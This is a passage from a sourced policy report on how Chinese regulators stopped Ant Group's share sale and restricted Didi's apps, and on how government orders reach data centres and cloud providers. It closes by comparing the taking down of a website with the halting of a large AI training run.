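Ant's payment and lending systems kept running. On 5 November, the day trading should have begun, the banking regulator denied a rumour that it would make banks stop lending jointly with Ant, according to Caixin's *Regulator Squashes Rumors Banks Can't Work With Ant Group on Joint Lending* (2020). The central bank's governor, Yi Gang, said in January 2021 that the authorities had made sure Ant kept offering its services and that Alipay payments were working as normal, according to Caixin's *Central Bank Governor Suggests Ant Group May Be Allowed to List* (2021). Nobody had asked Ant's engineers to switch anything off, so the speed of the suspension is not evidence of how quickly they would have done so.

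### Why officials stopped the sale

The most common explanation is that Ma's speech angered the leadership. Zhai and colleagues interviewed a dozen people, half of whom called the speech the trigger. One source described it as a punch in the regulators' faces. By their account, regulators then compiled reports on Ant, including one on how Huabei encouraged poor and young people to run up debt. The State Council's general office sent senior leaders, including President Xi Jinping, a report on public reaction to the speech. Regulators moved quickly after receiving written instructions from officials including Liu He. Zhai and colleagues do not describe any role for Ant's own party organisation.

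A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed Chinese officials, reported that Xi had personally decided to halt the sale (summarized in Malay Mail, 2020). Neither Ant nor the State Council's information office had confirmed the report.

Others stress that regulators were already worried about Ant's lending. This explanation rests partly on public documents that predate the speech, such as the September rules. Ant's listing documents also showed that only 2 per cent of the loans it had arranged were on its own balance sheet. That was about 42 billion yuan of a total of more than 2.1 trillion at the end of June 2020. If the 30 per cent rule had applied to all those loans, Ant would have had to fund about 630 billion yuan, nearly three times the 221 billion it hoped to raise from the share sale. It could have borrowed some of that money or made fewer loans, but either would have reduced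 the profits investors were paying for.

Regulators were also working on the draft lending rules before the speech, though officials may have rushed their publication. Lufax, another online lending platform, had told investors before its October listing in New York that regulators wanted lenders to fund 20 to 30 per cent of joint loans. Two people told Zhai and colleagues that Ant had also known the details for weeks, but Ant said it learned them only on 2 November.

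A Wall Street Journal report from February 2021, reprinted by Kanebridge News, suggested another motive. More than a dozen officials and government advisers said that Beijing had begun to investigate Ant's ownership before Ma spoke. The investigators found politically connected investors behind layers of holding companies. One was Boyu Capital, a private-equity firm co-founded by a grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin. Ant replied that it had fully disclosed its shareholders. An analyst quoted in the BBC's *Jack Ma's terrible week* suspected that officials were simply alarmed by how many people were borrowing money to buy the shares.

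Concern about lending does not explain the timing, because the September rules were five weeks old and Ant's loan figures were already public when the securities regulator approved the sale on 21 October. Poor coordination may partly explain it, since the central bank could have been worried about Ant while the securities regulator approved the sale. In April 2021, according to PYMNTS, the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing was investigating how the listing had won approval so quickly.

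The speech explains the timing much better. Without it, Ant would probably have listed on 5 November and faced the new lending rules afterwards, with its new shareholders bearing the loss. But anger alone does not explain why officials later demanded such detailed changes to Ant's business. Pekingnology's *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group* (2020) argues that those demands were too technical to be persecution. That is a fair point, but officials published the demands more than seven weeks after the suspension, so they are weak evidence of why officials acted on 3 November.

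### The overhaul

The four regulators summoned Ant again on 26 December 2020. In the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*, Pan said the regulators had faulted Ant for poor corporate governance, disregard for regulation, exclusion of rivals and harm to consumers. He set out five demands but no deadline, and told Ant to draw up its own plan and timetable while keeping its services running. The next day, Ant announced a working group and promised that the overhaul would not raise costs for consumers or partner institutions.

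Regulators held a third joint interview with Ant on 12 April 2021. By then the two sides had agreed on a more specific plan, which Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021) gives in translation. Ant added in a statement that a single consumer finance company would take over Huabei and Jiebei, according to Pekingnology's *On Ant Group and 34 tech companies* (2021).

| Area | Demand, December 2020 | Plan, April 2021 | Recorded result |
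|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Compete fairly, make transactions more transparent | Offer more ways to pay, end improper links between Alipay and the loan products | No completion date published |
| Credit data | Obtain a licence for personal credit reporting, protect privacy | Collect only the minimum data needed | New company, Qiantang Credit |
| Group structure | Set up a financial holding company | Put all financial businesses under it | Application accepted in June 2022, licence unconfirmed |
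| Lending | Follow the rules on financial risk | Limit debt, move loans to a consumer finance company | Company licensed by June 2021, more capital approved in December 2022 |
| Investment funds | Comply with securities and fund rules | Shrink Yu'e Bao, a very large money-market fund | No target published |

The lending change altered how Ant made money. It had mostly earned fees for passing borrowers to banks, whereas a consumer finance company earns interest on loans from its own balance sheet. An analyst at S&P Global pointed out in June 2021 that such a company's profit depends on what it pays for capital. Ant, which had reportedly resisted sharing customers' credit records, also set up Qiantang Credit to handle personal credit reporting. Caixin's *Speculation Mounts Over Revival of Ant Group's IPO* (2024) describes both lending and payments as weaker after the overhaul, and attributes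 this to competition as well as regulation.

In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma, who had held more than half of the voting rights, would give up control. He had largely withdrawn from public life after the speech, and he returned to China later in 2023. Neither published list of demands included this change in control, though both included better corporate governance. *China Ends Ant Group's Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M* (Xu, 2023) describes the change as part of the overhaul, so officials may have asked for it in private. Alternatively, Ma may have offered it in the hope of a quicker settlement.

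Some of the delay was on the government's side, because Ant had to wait for regulators to license it as a financial holding company. The central bank accepted Ant's application in June 2022, about 18 months after the demand, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *China's central bank accepts Ant's application for financial holding company*. By July 2023 a new body, the National Financial Regulatory Administration, was mainly responsible for the decision. The Standard's *Ant Group reportedly taking another swing at HK IPO*, published after the fine, describes Ant as still seeking the licence.

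### The fine and the two clocks

In January 2023, a central bank official said Ant and 13 other platform companies had "basically completed" their rectification, Feng reported in *Ant Group revamp 'basically completed', says central bank official*. Ant's penalty followed on 7 July and totalled 7.123 billion yuan (about $984 million), including confiscated income, according to the securities regulator's statement quoted in Hong Kong Free Press' *China's Ant Group fined almost US$1 billion* (2023). The violations concerned payments, consumer protection and money-laundering controls, among other areas, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. Alipay's share was a fine of 2.231 billion yuan and 831 million yuan in confiscated income, according to the translated notice in Hedgeye's *Details of Ant Fine of 7.12bn RMB*.

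The central bank also ordered Ant to stop operating Xianghubao, a scheme in which members shared one another's medical bills, and to compensate its users. Xu noted that Ant had already closed the scheme in 2021.

Ant said on the day of the fine that its rectification was complete. The regulators were more guarded, saying in a joint statement that platform companies had corrected most of the prominent problems in their financial businesses (Fan, 2023, *Regulators fine Ant Group 7.12b yuan for violations*).

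| What officials wanted | Counted from | Time to first effect | Time to full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listing on 5 November 2020 | Interview, 2 November 2020 | One day | One day |
| Overhaul of Ant's business | Interview, 26 December 2020 | Six months at most (consumer finance licence) | About 30 months by Ant's account; unconfirmed by regulators |
| Financial holding company | Interview, 26 December 2020 | About 18 months (application accepted) | Unknown |

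The one-day figure depends on treating the interview of 2 November as the order to stop the sale. Liu He and others had given written instructions earlier, on an unpublished date. If officials decided to stop the sale soon after Ma's speech on 24 October, they took up to ten days to do it, and the interview was one of the last steps.

The exchange only suspended the listing, but Ant Group has never revived the sale. By August 2026, the listing under discussion was a smaller one in Hong Kong for the company's overseas arm, Ant International, according to *After restructuring, Ant Group reinvents itself around AI and Alipay+* (Shi, 2026).

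## What did the removal of Didi's apps stop, and what kept running?

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after the CAC had urged it to wait. Chinese officials could not make the New York Stock Exchange stop the listing, though the Shanghai exchange had stopped Ant's. Over the next nine days, the CAC barred Didi from registering new users and ordered app stores to remove 26 of its apps. People who already had the main app could still order rides, and they took almost 26 million rides a day over the next three months.

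### The advice to wait

Didi filed confidentially for its New York listing in April 2021. Only unnamed sources have described what officials told it before the sale. The Wall Street Journal reported that the CAC had suggested a delay weeks beforehand and urged Didi to review its network security, according to Euronews (2021). Bloomberg dated a similar request to about April, according to Fortune (2021). *How Didi's data debacle doomed China's love affair with Wall Street* (Chandler, McGregor and Barrett, 2021) adds that officials were uneasy about sensitive information on Didi's maps. Didi replied that it had never received an explicit warning. This denies only an explicit warning, so officials probably did advise a delay, though perhaps without making it sound like an order.

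The advice had little legal force. Chandler and colleagues note that the CAC had no jurisdiction over foreign listings and had never stopped one. Angela Zhang, a law professor in Hong Kong, told them that Didi may have underestimated the CAC's leverage because there were no public precedents. Didi also had strong reasons to go ahead, since its investors wanted a payout and senior managers had granted themselves $3 billion in stock options before the sale. Thomas Gatley, an analyst in Beijing, thought they feared that a delayed listing would never happen.

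Window guidance worked on ByteDance in the same few months that it failed on Didi. Fortune reported that ByteDance put its plans for a foreign listing on hold indefinitely after officials told it to address data-security risks, although regulators had never explicitly called for a delay. ByteDance may have been more cautious, or it may have had less to lose by waiting.

An investor lawsuit in New York could have established what the CAC told Didi, but it was settled before trial. The investors accused Didi of concealing and disobeying a government order to postpone its IPO, and a judge found their claims strong enough to proceed, according to Capital Brief's *Chinese ride-hailing company Didi Global to face US lawsuit*. In January 2025 the court ordered Didi to testify about its dealings with Chinese regulators and rejected its argument that Chinese law forbade this, according to Law360's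 *Hechler v. Didi Global Inc. et al*. Didi then agreed to pay $740 million to end the case, but denied any wrongdoing in a statement quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese Ride-Hailer Didi Agrees to Pay USD740 Million*. The court approved the settlement in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Didi’s $740 Million IPO Investor Settlement Gets Court Approval* (2026).

### The orders of July 2021

The first order came on Friday 2 July, two days after the listing and before trading opened in New York. In a notice posted at 19:19 Beijing time, the CAC's Cybersecurity Review Office announced a review of Didi and said the company would stop registering new users during the review. The office said the halt was meant to help the review and "guard against the expansion of risks", as translated in DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021).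 Didi had to carry out this order itself. It had suspended registrations by Saturday, according to Caixin's *China’s Cybersecurity Regulator Orders Didi Removed From App Stores* (2021).

The office cited the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Cybersecurity Review Measures. The Measures, in force since June 2020, fitted the case awkwardly. They covered purchases of network equipment or services by operators of critical information infrastructure, and the risk that such purchases could expose the operator to sabotage, data theft or a cut in supply. The notice mentioned neither a purchase nor the New York listing. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, this was the office's first publicly announced review under the Measures. On 5 July the office opened reviews of three more apps, run by two other companies with American listings, and barred those apps from registering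 new users too.

On Sunday 4 July the CAC acted against Didi on a different legal ground. It said verified complaints showed serious violations in how Didi collected and used personal information. Under the Cybersecurity Law, it ordered app stores to take down the main app, Didi Chuxing, and told Didi to correct the problem. Inside Privacy found it unclear whether this order was connected to the security review. The CAC had treated other companies more gently in May, when it named 105 apps that collected unnecessary personal data and required their operators to make corrections.

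DiDi (2021) told investors the same day that people could no longer download the app in China once the stores had removed it, but that existing users "may continue using it". The company expected to lose some revenue in China. It said it maintained "normal operations globally" apart from the two restrictions.

The third order, on Friday 9 July, covered 25 more apps, including the business version of the ride service and apps for finance and delivery. *Didi warns of 'adverse impact' after 25 apps are removed* (Chan, 2021) reports that Didi had complied by Monday. The CAC later counted 41 Didi apps, so the orders apparently left some in the stores.

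Apple runs the app store for iPhones, and Chinese phone makers and internet companies run the main stores for Android phones. It is unclear exactly when each store removed Didi, but Chan wrote on 12 July that the main app had gone a week earlier, which means within about a day of the order. Ng reports in *Didi wiped off app stores in China after mega IPO* that Apple had invested $1 billion in Didi in 2016 and that one of its vice-presidents sat on Didi's board. There is no sign that these ties slowed the removal.

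| Part of the business | Who had to act | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts | Didi | Stopped by 3 July 2021, reopened in January 2023 |
| Downloads of the main app | App stores | Ordered to stop on 4 July 2021, resumed in January 2023 |
| Downloads of 25 other apps | App stores | Ordered to stop on 9 July 2021, stopped by 12 July |
| Apps already on phones | Nobody | Kept working |
| Didi's service inside WeChat | Nobody | Kept working for existing users |
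| Servers that match riders with drivers | Nobody, as far as is known | Kept working |

### Rides during the ban

Removing an app from a store stops only new installations. Copies already on phones keep working because they connect directly to the company's servers. Customers without the app could still order rides through a mini program, a small service inside WeChat, if they already had a Didi account.

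According to the results DiDi (2021) published in December, rides in China fell by 8 per cent, from 2,570 million in the second quarter of 2021, the last before the orders, to 2,356 million in the third. Revenue from these rides fell by 13 per cent to 39 billion yuan, and an adjusted profit of 1.7 billion yuan became a small loss. Outside China, where the orders did not apply, rides and food deliveries rose by 15 per cent. Even if the ban caused the whole fall in China, more than nine rides in ten continued, and Covid-19 restrictions may have caused part of it by reducing demand for travel.

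Investors reacted faster than riders. Didi's shares fell 5 per cent on the day of the first order and a further 25 per cent the following Tuesday, when trading resumed after a holiday weekend.

A ban on new customers does more harm the longer it lasts, because a company loses some users every month and can't replace them. Michigan Public (2021) reported that in December 2021 Didi still could not sign up new users or drivers. Its revenue fell by 19 per cent in 2022, to 140.8 billion yuan, but South China Morning Post's *Ride-hailing giant Didi Global narrows losses despite China’s cybersecurity fine* links the decline to Covid-19 outbreaks in the second and fourth quarters, when people took fewer rides.

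The effect on market share is just as hard to measure. Didi handled 88 per cent of China's ride-hailing trips in late 2020. The law firm Reed Smith's *Extraterritorial application of China's law to a non-China entity* (2022) attributes a later loss of share to the ban on new users but gives no figure. Momentum Works' *Our thoughts on DiDi's 1st annual report after delisting* says Gaode, Alibaba's mapping app, had gained significant share, though most people still preferred Didi.

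### The fine, the delisting and the return

On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. Reed Smith calculated that the company's fine was about 4.6 per cent of its 2021 revenue, close to the 5 per cent maximum under the Personal Information Protection Law.

The CAC listed 16 violations involving 64.7 billion pieces of personal information, according to the translation by Webster (2022), in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*. Among other things, it found that Didi had:

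- taken nearly 12 million screenshots from the photo albums on users' phones
- collected 107 million pieces of facial recognition data from passengers without sufficient need
- stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers without encryption
- analysed where passengers intended to travel without clearly telling them

None of the published violations concerned the share sale or a transfer of data abroad. The CAC said its security review had also found data handling that seriously affected national security, but kept the details secret. In the same passage, it accused Didi of refusing to meet regulators' "clear requirements" and of feigning compliance. The accusation could refer to the advice about the listing, to Didi's conduct during the review, or to both.

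The CAC also said that Didi's illegal conduct had begun in June 2015 and continued "to this day", and that the company had not fully reformed when regulators told it to. If that is right, removing the apps over Didi's handling of personal data failed in its stated aim, since the company was still mishandling its remaining users' data a year later. But the CAC had a reason to date the violations this way. The Personal Information Protection Law took effect only in November 2021, four months after the removals, and conduct that had ended in July 2021 would have been hard to punish under it.

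By then Didi had left the New York exchange. Its board approved the delisting plan on 3 December 2021, along with a plan to list in Hong Kong, and the delisting took effect in June 2022. No regulator published an order to delist. In its annual report for 2021, filed with the American securities regulator, the SEC, Didi said it would not apply to list on another exchange until it had left New York, so shareholders had to give up the New York listing with no date set for a new one.

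Officials had wanted Didi to delay its listing, and it thus withdrew within a year of going public. But Didi kept the $4.4 billion it had raised. The fine and the later settlement with investors came to about $1.9 billion, less than half of that. Lost business added to Didi's costs, and its shareholders lost much more. The company's market value fell from about $67.5 billion when it listed to $18.8 billion by the time the judge let their lawsuit proceed, Capital Brief reported.

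In January 2023, about 18 months after the first order, Didi resumed registering new users and its apps returned to the stores. Its business in China recovered that year, helped by the end of Covid-19 restrictions. In the third quarter it averaged a record 31.3 million rides a day in China, according to TechNode's *Didi's growth momentum continues in Q3 as Chinese return to regular activities* (2023). The average in the quarter before the ban had been about 28 million.

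### Why the removals were fast and the rest was slow

Removing an app takes little work because a store's staff only have to withdraw one listing and don't need to know anything about the developer's systems. A store that refused would be in conflict with its own regulator over another company's conduct. Officials can confirm the removal by searching for the app. These conditions explain why the CAC could get 26 apps removed in about a week, and they would apply to almost any consumer app in China.

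They do not apply to the other half of the 4 July order, which required Didi to correct how it handled data. Only Didi's engineers could make those corrections, which covered dozens of apps and billions of records, and officials could not confirm them from outside. If the return to the app stores marks full compliance, compliance took about 18 months, while the order's first effect took about a day.

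Regulators were responsible for part of that delay. Under the rules, an ordinary review should end within 60 working days, or about three months. If the agencies involved disagree, they can take another 45 working days and extend that period as well. The CAC announced a penalty more than a year after the review began, and Didi's apps returned six months later. It is unknown how much of this time Didi spent on corrections and how much waiting for a decision.

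### Why officials left the service running

The CAC has not explained why it let the rides continue, though it had stronger measures available. When it announced the fine, it listed suspending a business and closing websites among the penalties it uses in such cases. Didi's SEC filing shows that its Chinese affiliates also depended on state licences for ride-hailing, data centre services and online transactions. MIIT, which issues some of these licences, was one of the agencies behind the security review, so officials could have coordinated a shutdown.

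Stopping a running service was not technically difficult either. After drivers murdered two passengers in 2018, Didi suspended its carpooling service, Hitch, for more than a year.

Officials probably let Didi keep serving existing users because of the harm a shutdown would have caused. Didi had 88 per cent of the market, so no rival could have absorbed its passengers at short notice, and millions of drivers would have lost income overnight. A shutdown would have hurt the same people whose privacy officials said they were protecting. Halting new sign-ups put pressure on the company and its investors, while most of the public noticed little.

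This choice is harder to reconcile with the official concern about data security. Didi held travel records that could reveal the habits of government staff. In 2015 the state news agency Xinhua had published a report, based on Didi's data, on how busy different ministries were. The ban on new users left the existing records on Didi's servers. A Didi vice-president said that the company stored all its Chinese users' data in China and could not pass it to the United States. Officials who believed that the data was about to leak would have had good reason to cut the servers off from foreign networks or take control of them, but there is no public evidence that they did either. The removals make more sense as punishment and as a warning to other companies that were planning to list abroad. Within days of the first order, the State Council promised new rules for overseas listings, and the securities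 regulator was reportedly planning to let officials block them.

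## How does an order reach data centres and cloud servers?

To stop a server, Chinese officials usually go through the company that houses it or rents it out. A regulator or the police contact this provider, and its staff or software then block an address, suspend a customer or disconnect a machine. The provider reports back when it has finished. Chinese rules describe parts of this process in detail, and the police held a national drill of it in August 2017. Almost all the public evidence concerns websites and malicious software. The 2021 Didi case adds little, because officials left the company's servers alone. There is no known case in which officials used this process to stop a large AI training job.

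### Licences and the website register

A company needs a telecoms licence to run a data centre or sell cloud services in China. The official catalogue of telecoms businesses counts cloud services as data centre business, under the name "internet resource collaboration". MIIT's *互联网数据中心客户数据安全保护实施指引* (2025), a guide to protecting data centre customers' data, divides the business into server hosting, data storage and computing, and counts AI model training and the scheduling of computing power as computing. A firm that rents out machines for AI training therefore falls within MIIT's licensing system, even if it never runs a public website.

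The licence also gives officials a Chinese company to contact when a cloud service has a foreign brand. Amazon's cloud in China, for example, runs through Beijing Sinnet Technology. In August 2017 Sinnet told customers to stop using unapproved virtual private networks (VPNs), which can carry traffic past China's internet filters. A Sinnet employee said the company was acting on government instructions and would shut down the services of clients it caught, according to Reuters' *Amazon China partner, Sinnet tells user to stop using illegal VPNs* (2017). Amazon's spokesman described the notice as a reminder of customers' obligations. It is unknown whether Sinnet cut anyone off. Ma found no public sign of a party organisation at Sinnet, which suggests that a provider can receive and pass on such instructions without one.

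MIIT's *增值电信业务扩大对外开放试点方案* (2024) allows foreign companies to wholly own data centres, internet access businesses and content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to users, in approved pilot areas. It removed the previous limits on foreign shareholdings, but a company must register and keep its equipment in the same pilot area, so one local regulator can reach both its managers and its machines.

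China keeps a separate register of websites. The owner of a site on a mainland server must obtain a registration number, known as an ICP filing, through the hosting provider, which checks the owner's identity. The filing connects a domain name to an owner and a provider, so an official who objects to a page can quickly find out whom to contact. The system is about two decades old. The *Detailed Rules on Internet Site Management Work* (2005), issued by MIIT's predecessor, the Ministry of Information Industry, were already addressed to access providers, domain registrars and the organisations that register internet addresses.

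The police keep a second register. In a model notice for cloud companies to send to their customers, UCloud (2017) told website owners in Beijing and Shanghai to register with the police within 30 days. If they did not, the cloud company would "cooperate with the public security authorities to take related measures". The notice did not specify the measures, but a hosting company can take a site offline.

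### From a notice to a server

The clearest account of the whole route is in MIIT's *Public Internet Cybersecurity Threat Monitoring and Mitigation Measures* (2017), which took effect on 1 January 2018. They cover malicious addresses and programs, security flaws and hacked systems. An order under the measures goes through these steps:

1. A telecoms carrier, internet company or security firm finds a threat. If the threat is in its own systems, it must deal with it immediately. If others are involved, it must report the threat to MIIT and the provincial communications administration.
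2. A specialist body checks the report and recommends a response. This is usually CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, or a research institute under MIIT.
3. MIIT or the provincial administration reviews the recommendation and decides what to do.
4. Officials notify the provider in writing or through an electronic channel whose source it can verify. In an emergency they may telephone first and send the written notice later.
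5. The provider carries out the order within the time the notice allows. Each provider must already have named a department, a responsible manager and a contact person for this work.
6. The provider reports the result, and the specialist body verifies it.

A provider that doesn't act faces a regulatory interview, a warning or a fine under the Cybersecurity Law. The owner of a blocked address can appeal within 10 working days, and officials then have 30 working days to reply. (DigiChina's English translation mistakenly has 10.) The block can stay in place during the appeal, so a business that officials cut off by mistake could lose about two months of trade.

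The measures set no standard response time. Each notice has its own deadline, and the notices are not public, so we can't calculate how long an order typically takes to have its first effect. The telephone rule removes one source of delay, because a provider's staff can start work before the paperwork arrives.

What the provider does next matters as much as how fast it does it. The three most likely actions have quite different effects:

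| Action | What the provider does | What stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an address | Filters traffic to an IP address or domain name | Public access through that address | The server, and any other address that leads to it |
| Suspend a customer | Disables the account in the cloud's management software | The customer's services on that cloud | Copies with other providers |
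| Disconnect a server | Switches off its network port or its power | Public access, or with the power off, everything on the machine | Copies on other machines |

Blocking is the easiest to reverse. It also requires the least knowledge of the customer's systems, which helps explain why MIIT's measures mention it first. Disconnecting a single server may achieve little in a modern cloud, because the management software can restart the customer's service on another machine. To stop the service for good, the provider has to suspend the account.

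The police don't need to go through MIIT, because they have their own powers under the Cybersecurity Law and separate inspection rules, the Ministry of Public Security's *Regulations on Internet Security Supervision and Inspection by Public Security Bodies* (2018). A provider's duty staff may therefore get calls from two agencies about the same customer, or three if the CAC objects to the content.

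### The command systems

Data centre and access providers run information security management systems that connect to matching systems at the regulator, because telephone calls and written notices are too slow for monitoring millions of addresses. The regulator sends commands through this connection, and the provider's system sends back data and results.

MIIT has had test standards for these systems since at least 2012. The current one, *YD/T 2406-2017* (2017), covers data centre and access providers' systems and interfaces. *YD/T 3214-2017* (2017) covers the interface for cloud services, and a police standard, *GA 1277.7-2023* (2023), sets security management requirements for the cloud. It is unconfirmed how quickly any of the three requires providers to carry out commands.

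In October 2025 the procurement centre of Shanghai's Pudong district invited bids for a platform that the Shanghai Communications Administration would use to supervise the local telecoms market. The tender document, *上海市增值电信业务试点开放管理平台建设项目* (2025), sets a budget of 59 million yuan and allows up to 12 months for the work. Shanghai is one of the pilot areas for foreign-owned data centres, and officials wanted better supervision to accompany the opening to foreign owners.

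The information security part of the platform has 52 listed functions. Those that deal most directly with providers let the regulator:

- collect lists of the domain names, IP addresses and web addresses active in each data centre
- search the access logs that providers keep
- send monitoring rules to a provider's system, which records any matching traffic and reports it
- trace malicious addresses on clouds and content delivery networks, and have them dealt with through the command channel

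Commands can also start at MIIT. The platform must identify which link an MIIT command came through and return the result by the same link. It must also exchange data with MIIT's information security system, which suggests that the national part of the network already exists and Shanghai is adding to it.

Another part of the platform would speed up work between agencies. The police and the CAC would use their own accounts to circulate documents about illegal websites, and the platform would log each step automatically. At present, an order to take down a site may be delayed while one agency writes to another.

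The tender specifies what officials wanted to buy, but it is not evidence that the platform works, and it is unconfirmed whether the platform is running. The required two-second response time applies to the regulator's own software, not to the removal of a website. The tender also does not specify whether a provider's system would carry out a blocking command automatically or pass it to an engineer for approval. Automatic blocking could take seconds. If an engineer had to approve the command, the time would depend on who was on duty and whether they questioned the order.

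Beyond websites, one module monitors generative AI applications, both registered Chinese ones and foreign ones, for security risks and unauthorised access. Another records the city's computing power, including servers, storage and racks, and measures network speeds between data centres. None of its listed functions stops a computing job. The closest thing to an off switch for equipment is a procedure in the part on international telecoms for shutdowns such as blocking a service or removing a device. It tracks each shutdown from the trigger to the report back, but it applies to cross-border telecoms services.

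### The drill of 3 August 2017

The best public evidence that officials have tried this route on a national scale is a police drill held on 3 August 2017, a few months before the Communist Party's 19th congress. According to a document attributed to a cyber police unit in Guangzhou, the Ministry of Public Security called the drill to improve online security for the congress and to deal with smaller websites that spread harmful information. An officer in Guangzhou confirmed the drill but gave no details, according to Reuters' *China Holds Drill to Shut Down ‘Harmful’ Websites* (2017).

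The ministry ordered data centre and cloud companies to take part. At least four participants confirmed it to Reuters. One was 21Vianet, which ran Microsoft's cloud in China and described itself as the country's largest data centre operator independent of the telecoms carriers. The total number of participants is unknown.

Police officers contacted the data centres and named the websites to target. The companies then practised shutting down the target pages quickly and reporting the site owner's contact details, the IP address and the location of the server. The reporting task tests whether a provider's records show who its customers are and which machine each one uses.

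The drill lasted three hours according to Reuters, and two and a half according to the BBC's *China holds drill to shut down 'harmful' websites* (2017), which also said that the drill had reportedly shut down a number of sites. 21Vianet and another provider, VeryCloud, had warned customers that their services might be briefly interrupted that Thursday afternoon. The warnings suggest that providers expected to work on live systems, since a simulated exercise would be unlikely to interrupt service.

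There seems to be no published account of how many pages went offline, whether they were real sites or test pages, how long each removal took or how many providers failed. The ministry and the CAC did not answer Reuters' requests for comment. Three hours was the length of the whole exercise, so it doesn't show how long a shutdown takes.

The drill also tested providers under favourable conditions. They knew the date in advance and could put extra staff on duty, while a real order might arrive at night or on a public holiday. The targets were web pages, which are much easier to remove than a large company's core service. However, the police ordered companies across the country, including the operator of an American firm's cloud, to take part at the same time, which required an up-to-date list of contacts and some confidence that the companies would answer.

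No later national drill of this kind seems to be on record. This is weak evidence that none took place, because the 2017 exercise became public mainly through notices to customers and a document that circulated online. If the police now test providers through the command systems, they could do so without interrupting anyone's service.

### Reporting an incident

Providers must also report information to officials, and the rules for this do set exact deadlines. Since 1 November 2025, the CAC's measures on incident reporting have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Incidents include attacks, equipment faults and natural disasters that damage networks or data. Operators must report the top three of four severity levels, according to CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

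The CAC's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), its published answers to questions about the measures, sets out the deadlines. The lower-level office has to pass on incidents in the top two levels, which gives a second deadline:

| Who has the incident | First report | Deadline | Onward report to national authorities | Longest total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | Its supervising department and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours |
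| Central party or government body | Its own cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Any other network operator | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours |

A large cloud company's deadline can depend on which system has failed. The one-hour rule would cover a fault in a system that the state has classed as critical infrastructure, and the four-hour rule would cover a fault in an ordinary shopping site.

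The first report must describe the affected systems, the time and place of the incident, the damage so far and what the operator has done about it. It should also cover the likely cause, the possible attackers and any help the operator needs. An operator that can't establish the cause in time may send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours. A full analysis is due within 30 days after the incident ends. Operators can report through a hotline (12387), a website, email, fax or two channels on WeChat.

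An operator that reports late, leaves things out or lies faces a heavier penalty if serious harm results. One that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may get a lighter penalty or none. This gives companies a reason to report quickly, but the obligation to report depends on their own assessment of how serious the incident is. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) points out that the main reporting duties were already in the Cybersecurity Law and the laws on data and personal information. The 2025 changes were mostly to the details, including the deadlines.

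These deadlines bind the company and the offices that pass on its report, but they do not limit how long officials can take to respond or how long a provider can take to carry out an order. They probably still speed up orders indirectly, because a company that has one hour to report an incident needs someone on duty day and night, and officials can call that person too.

### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

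A case from late 2021 shows how much officials depend on what companies choose to tell them. Log4j is a free software library that programs use to record their activity, and a great many servers worldwide rely on it. Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a flaw in it that could let an attacker run code on someone else's server. He reported the flaw on 24 November to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the library. MIIT learned of it only on 9 December, from a third party, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

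Telling the developers first is normal practice in computer security, because they can fix the problem before attackers learn of it. MIIT complained that Alibaba Cloud had not also told the ministry. On 22 December the ministry suspended the company for six months from a partnership for sharing information on security threats, according to Reuters' *China regulator suspends cyber security deal with Alibaba Cloud* (2021), which cited state-backed media reports. The Hacker News (2021) traced the story to 21st Century Business Herald, a Chinese business newspaper.

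It is less clear which rule Alibaba Cloud had broken. Regulations in force since September 2021 gave makers of network products two days to report flaws in their products to MIIT. Apache maintains Log4j, so this limit would apply to Alibaba Cloud only if the flaw also counted as a flaw in its own products, which may well have contained the library. The 2017 measures fit the case better, because they count software flaws as threats and require internet companies that find a threat affecting others to report it to MIIT "in a timely manner". They don't define "timely", but 15 days without reporting a flaw this serious would be hard to defend.

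The notice also accused Alibaba Cloud of failing to support the ministry's work on threats and vulnerabilities, according to a translation on the developer site SegmentFault. MIIT would consider restoring the partnership after six months, depending on how well the company had corrected its faults. Alibaba Cloud said publicly that it had not shared the information in time because it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was. It is unclear whether MIIT restored the partnership.

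The penalty was mild. MIIT announced no fine, took no action against the company's licences and did not interrupt any customer's service. Alibaba Cloud lost its place in a government programme and some of its reputation with government customers. MIIT also had a reason not to exclude the country's largest cloud company for long, since the suspension cut the ministry off from one of its better sources of security information.

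The case also shows a limit of the command systems. A regulator can use them to search logs or look for a known malicious address, but not to search for a flaw it has never heard of. The 2025 deadlines would not have solved this problem either, because they start with an incident that has caused harm, and a newly discovered flaw may not have harmed anyone yet. Officials got the information late because an engineer and his managers either did not think to tell them or did not think it was urgent.

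### Inference: a website and an AI training run

The rules and cases above allow a comparison between an order to take a customer's website offline and an order to stop a large AI training run. What follows is inference, because there is no known case of an order to stop a training run. In a training run, a company uses thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks, to adjust a model until it performs well on its training data.

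| | Customer's website | Large AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| How officials find it | Domain name, IP address, ICP filing | Records of the cloud provider or the AI company |
| Who can stop it | Hosting provider, domain registrar, telecoms carrier | AI company, cloud provider, or whoever controls the power |
| Effect of blocking its public address | Visitors can't reach it | Little or none |
| How officials check | Try to open the page | Inspect the site, the power use or the system logs |
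| How the owner can resume | Move the site to another host | Restart from a saved copy on other machines |
| Public evidence of use | The 2017 drill | None known |

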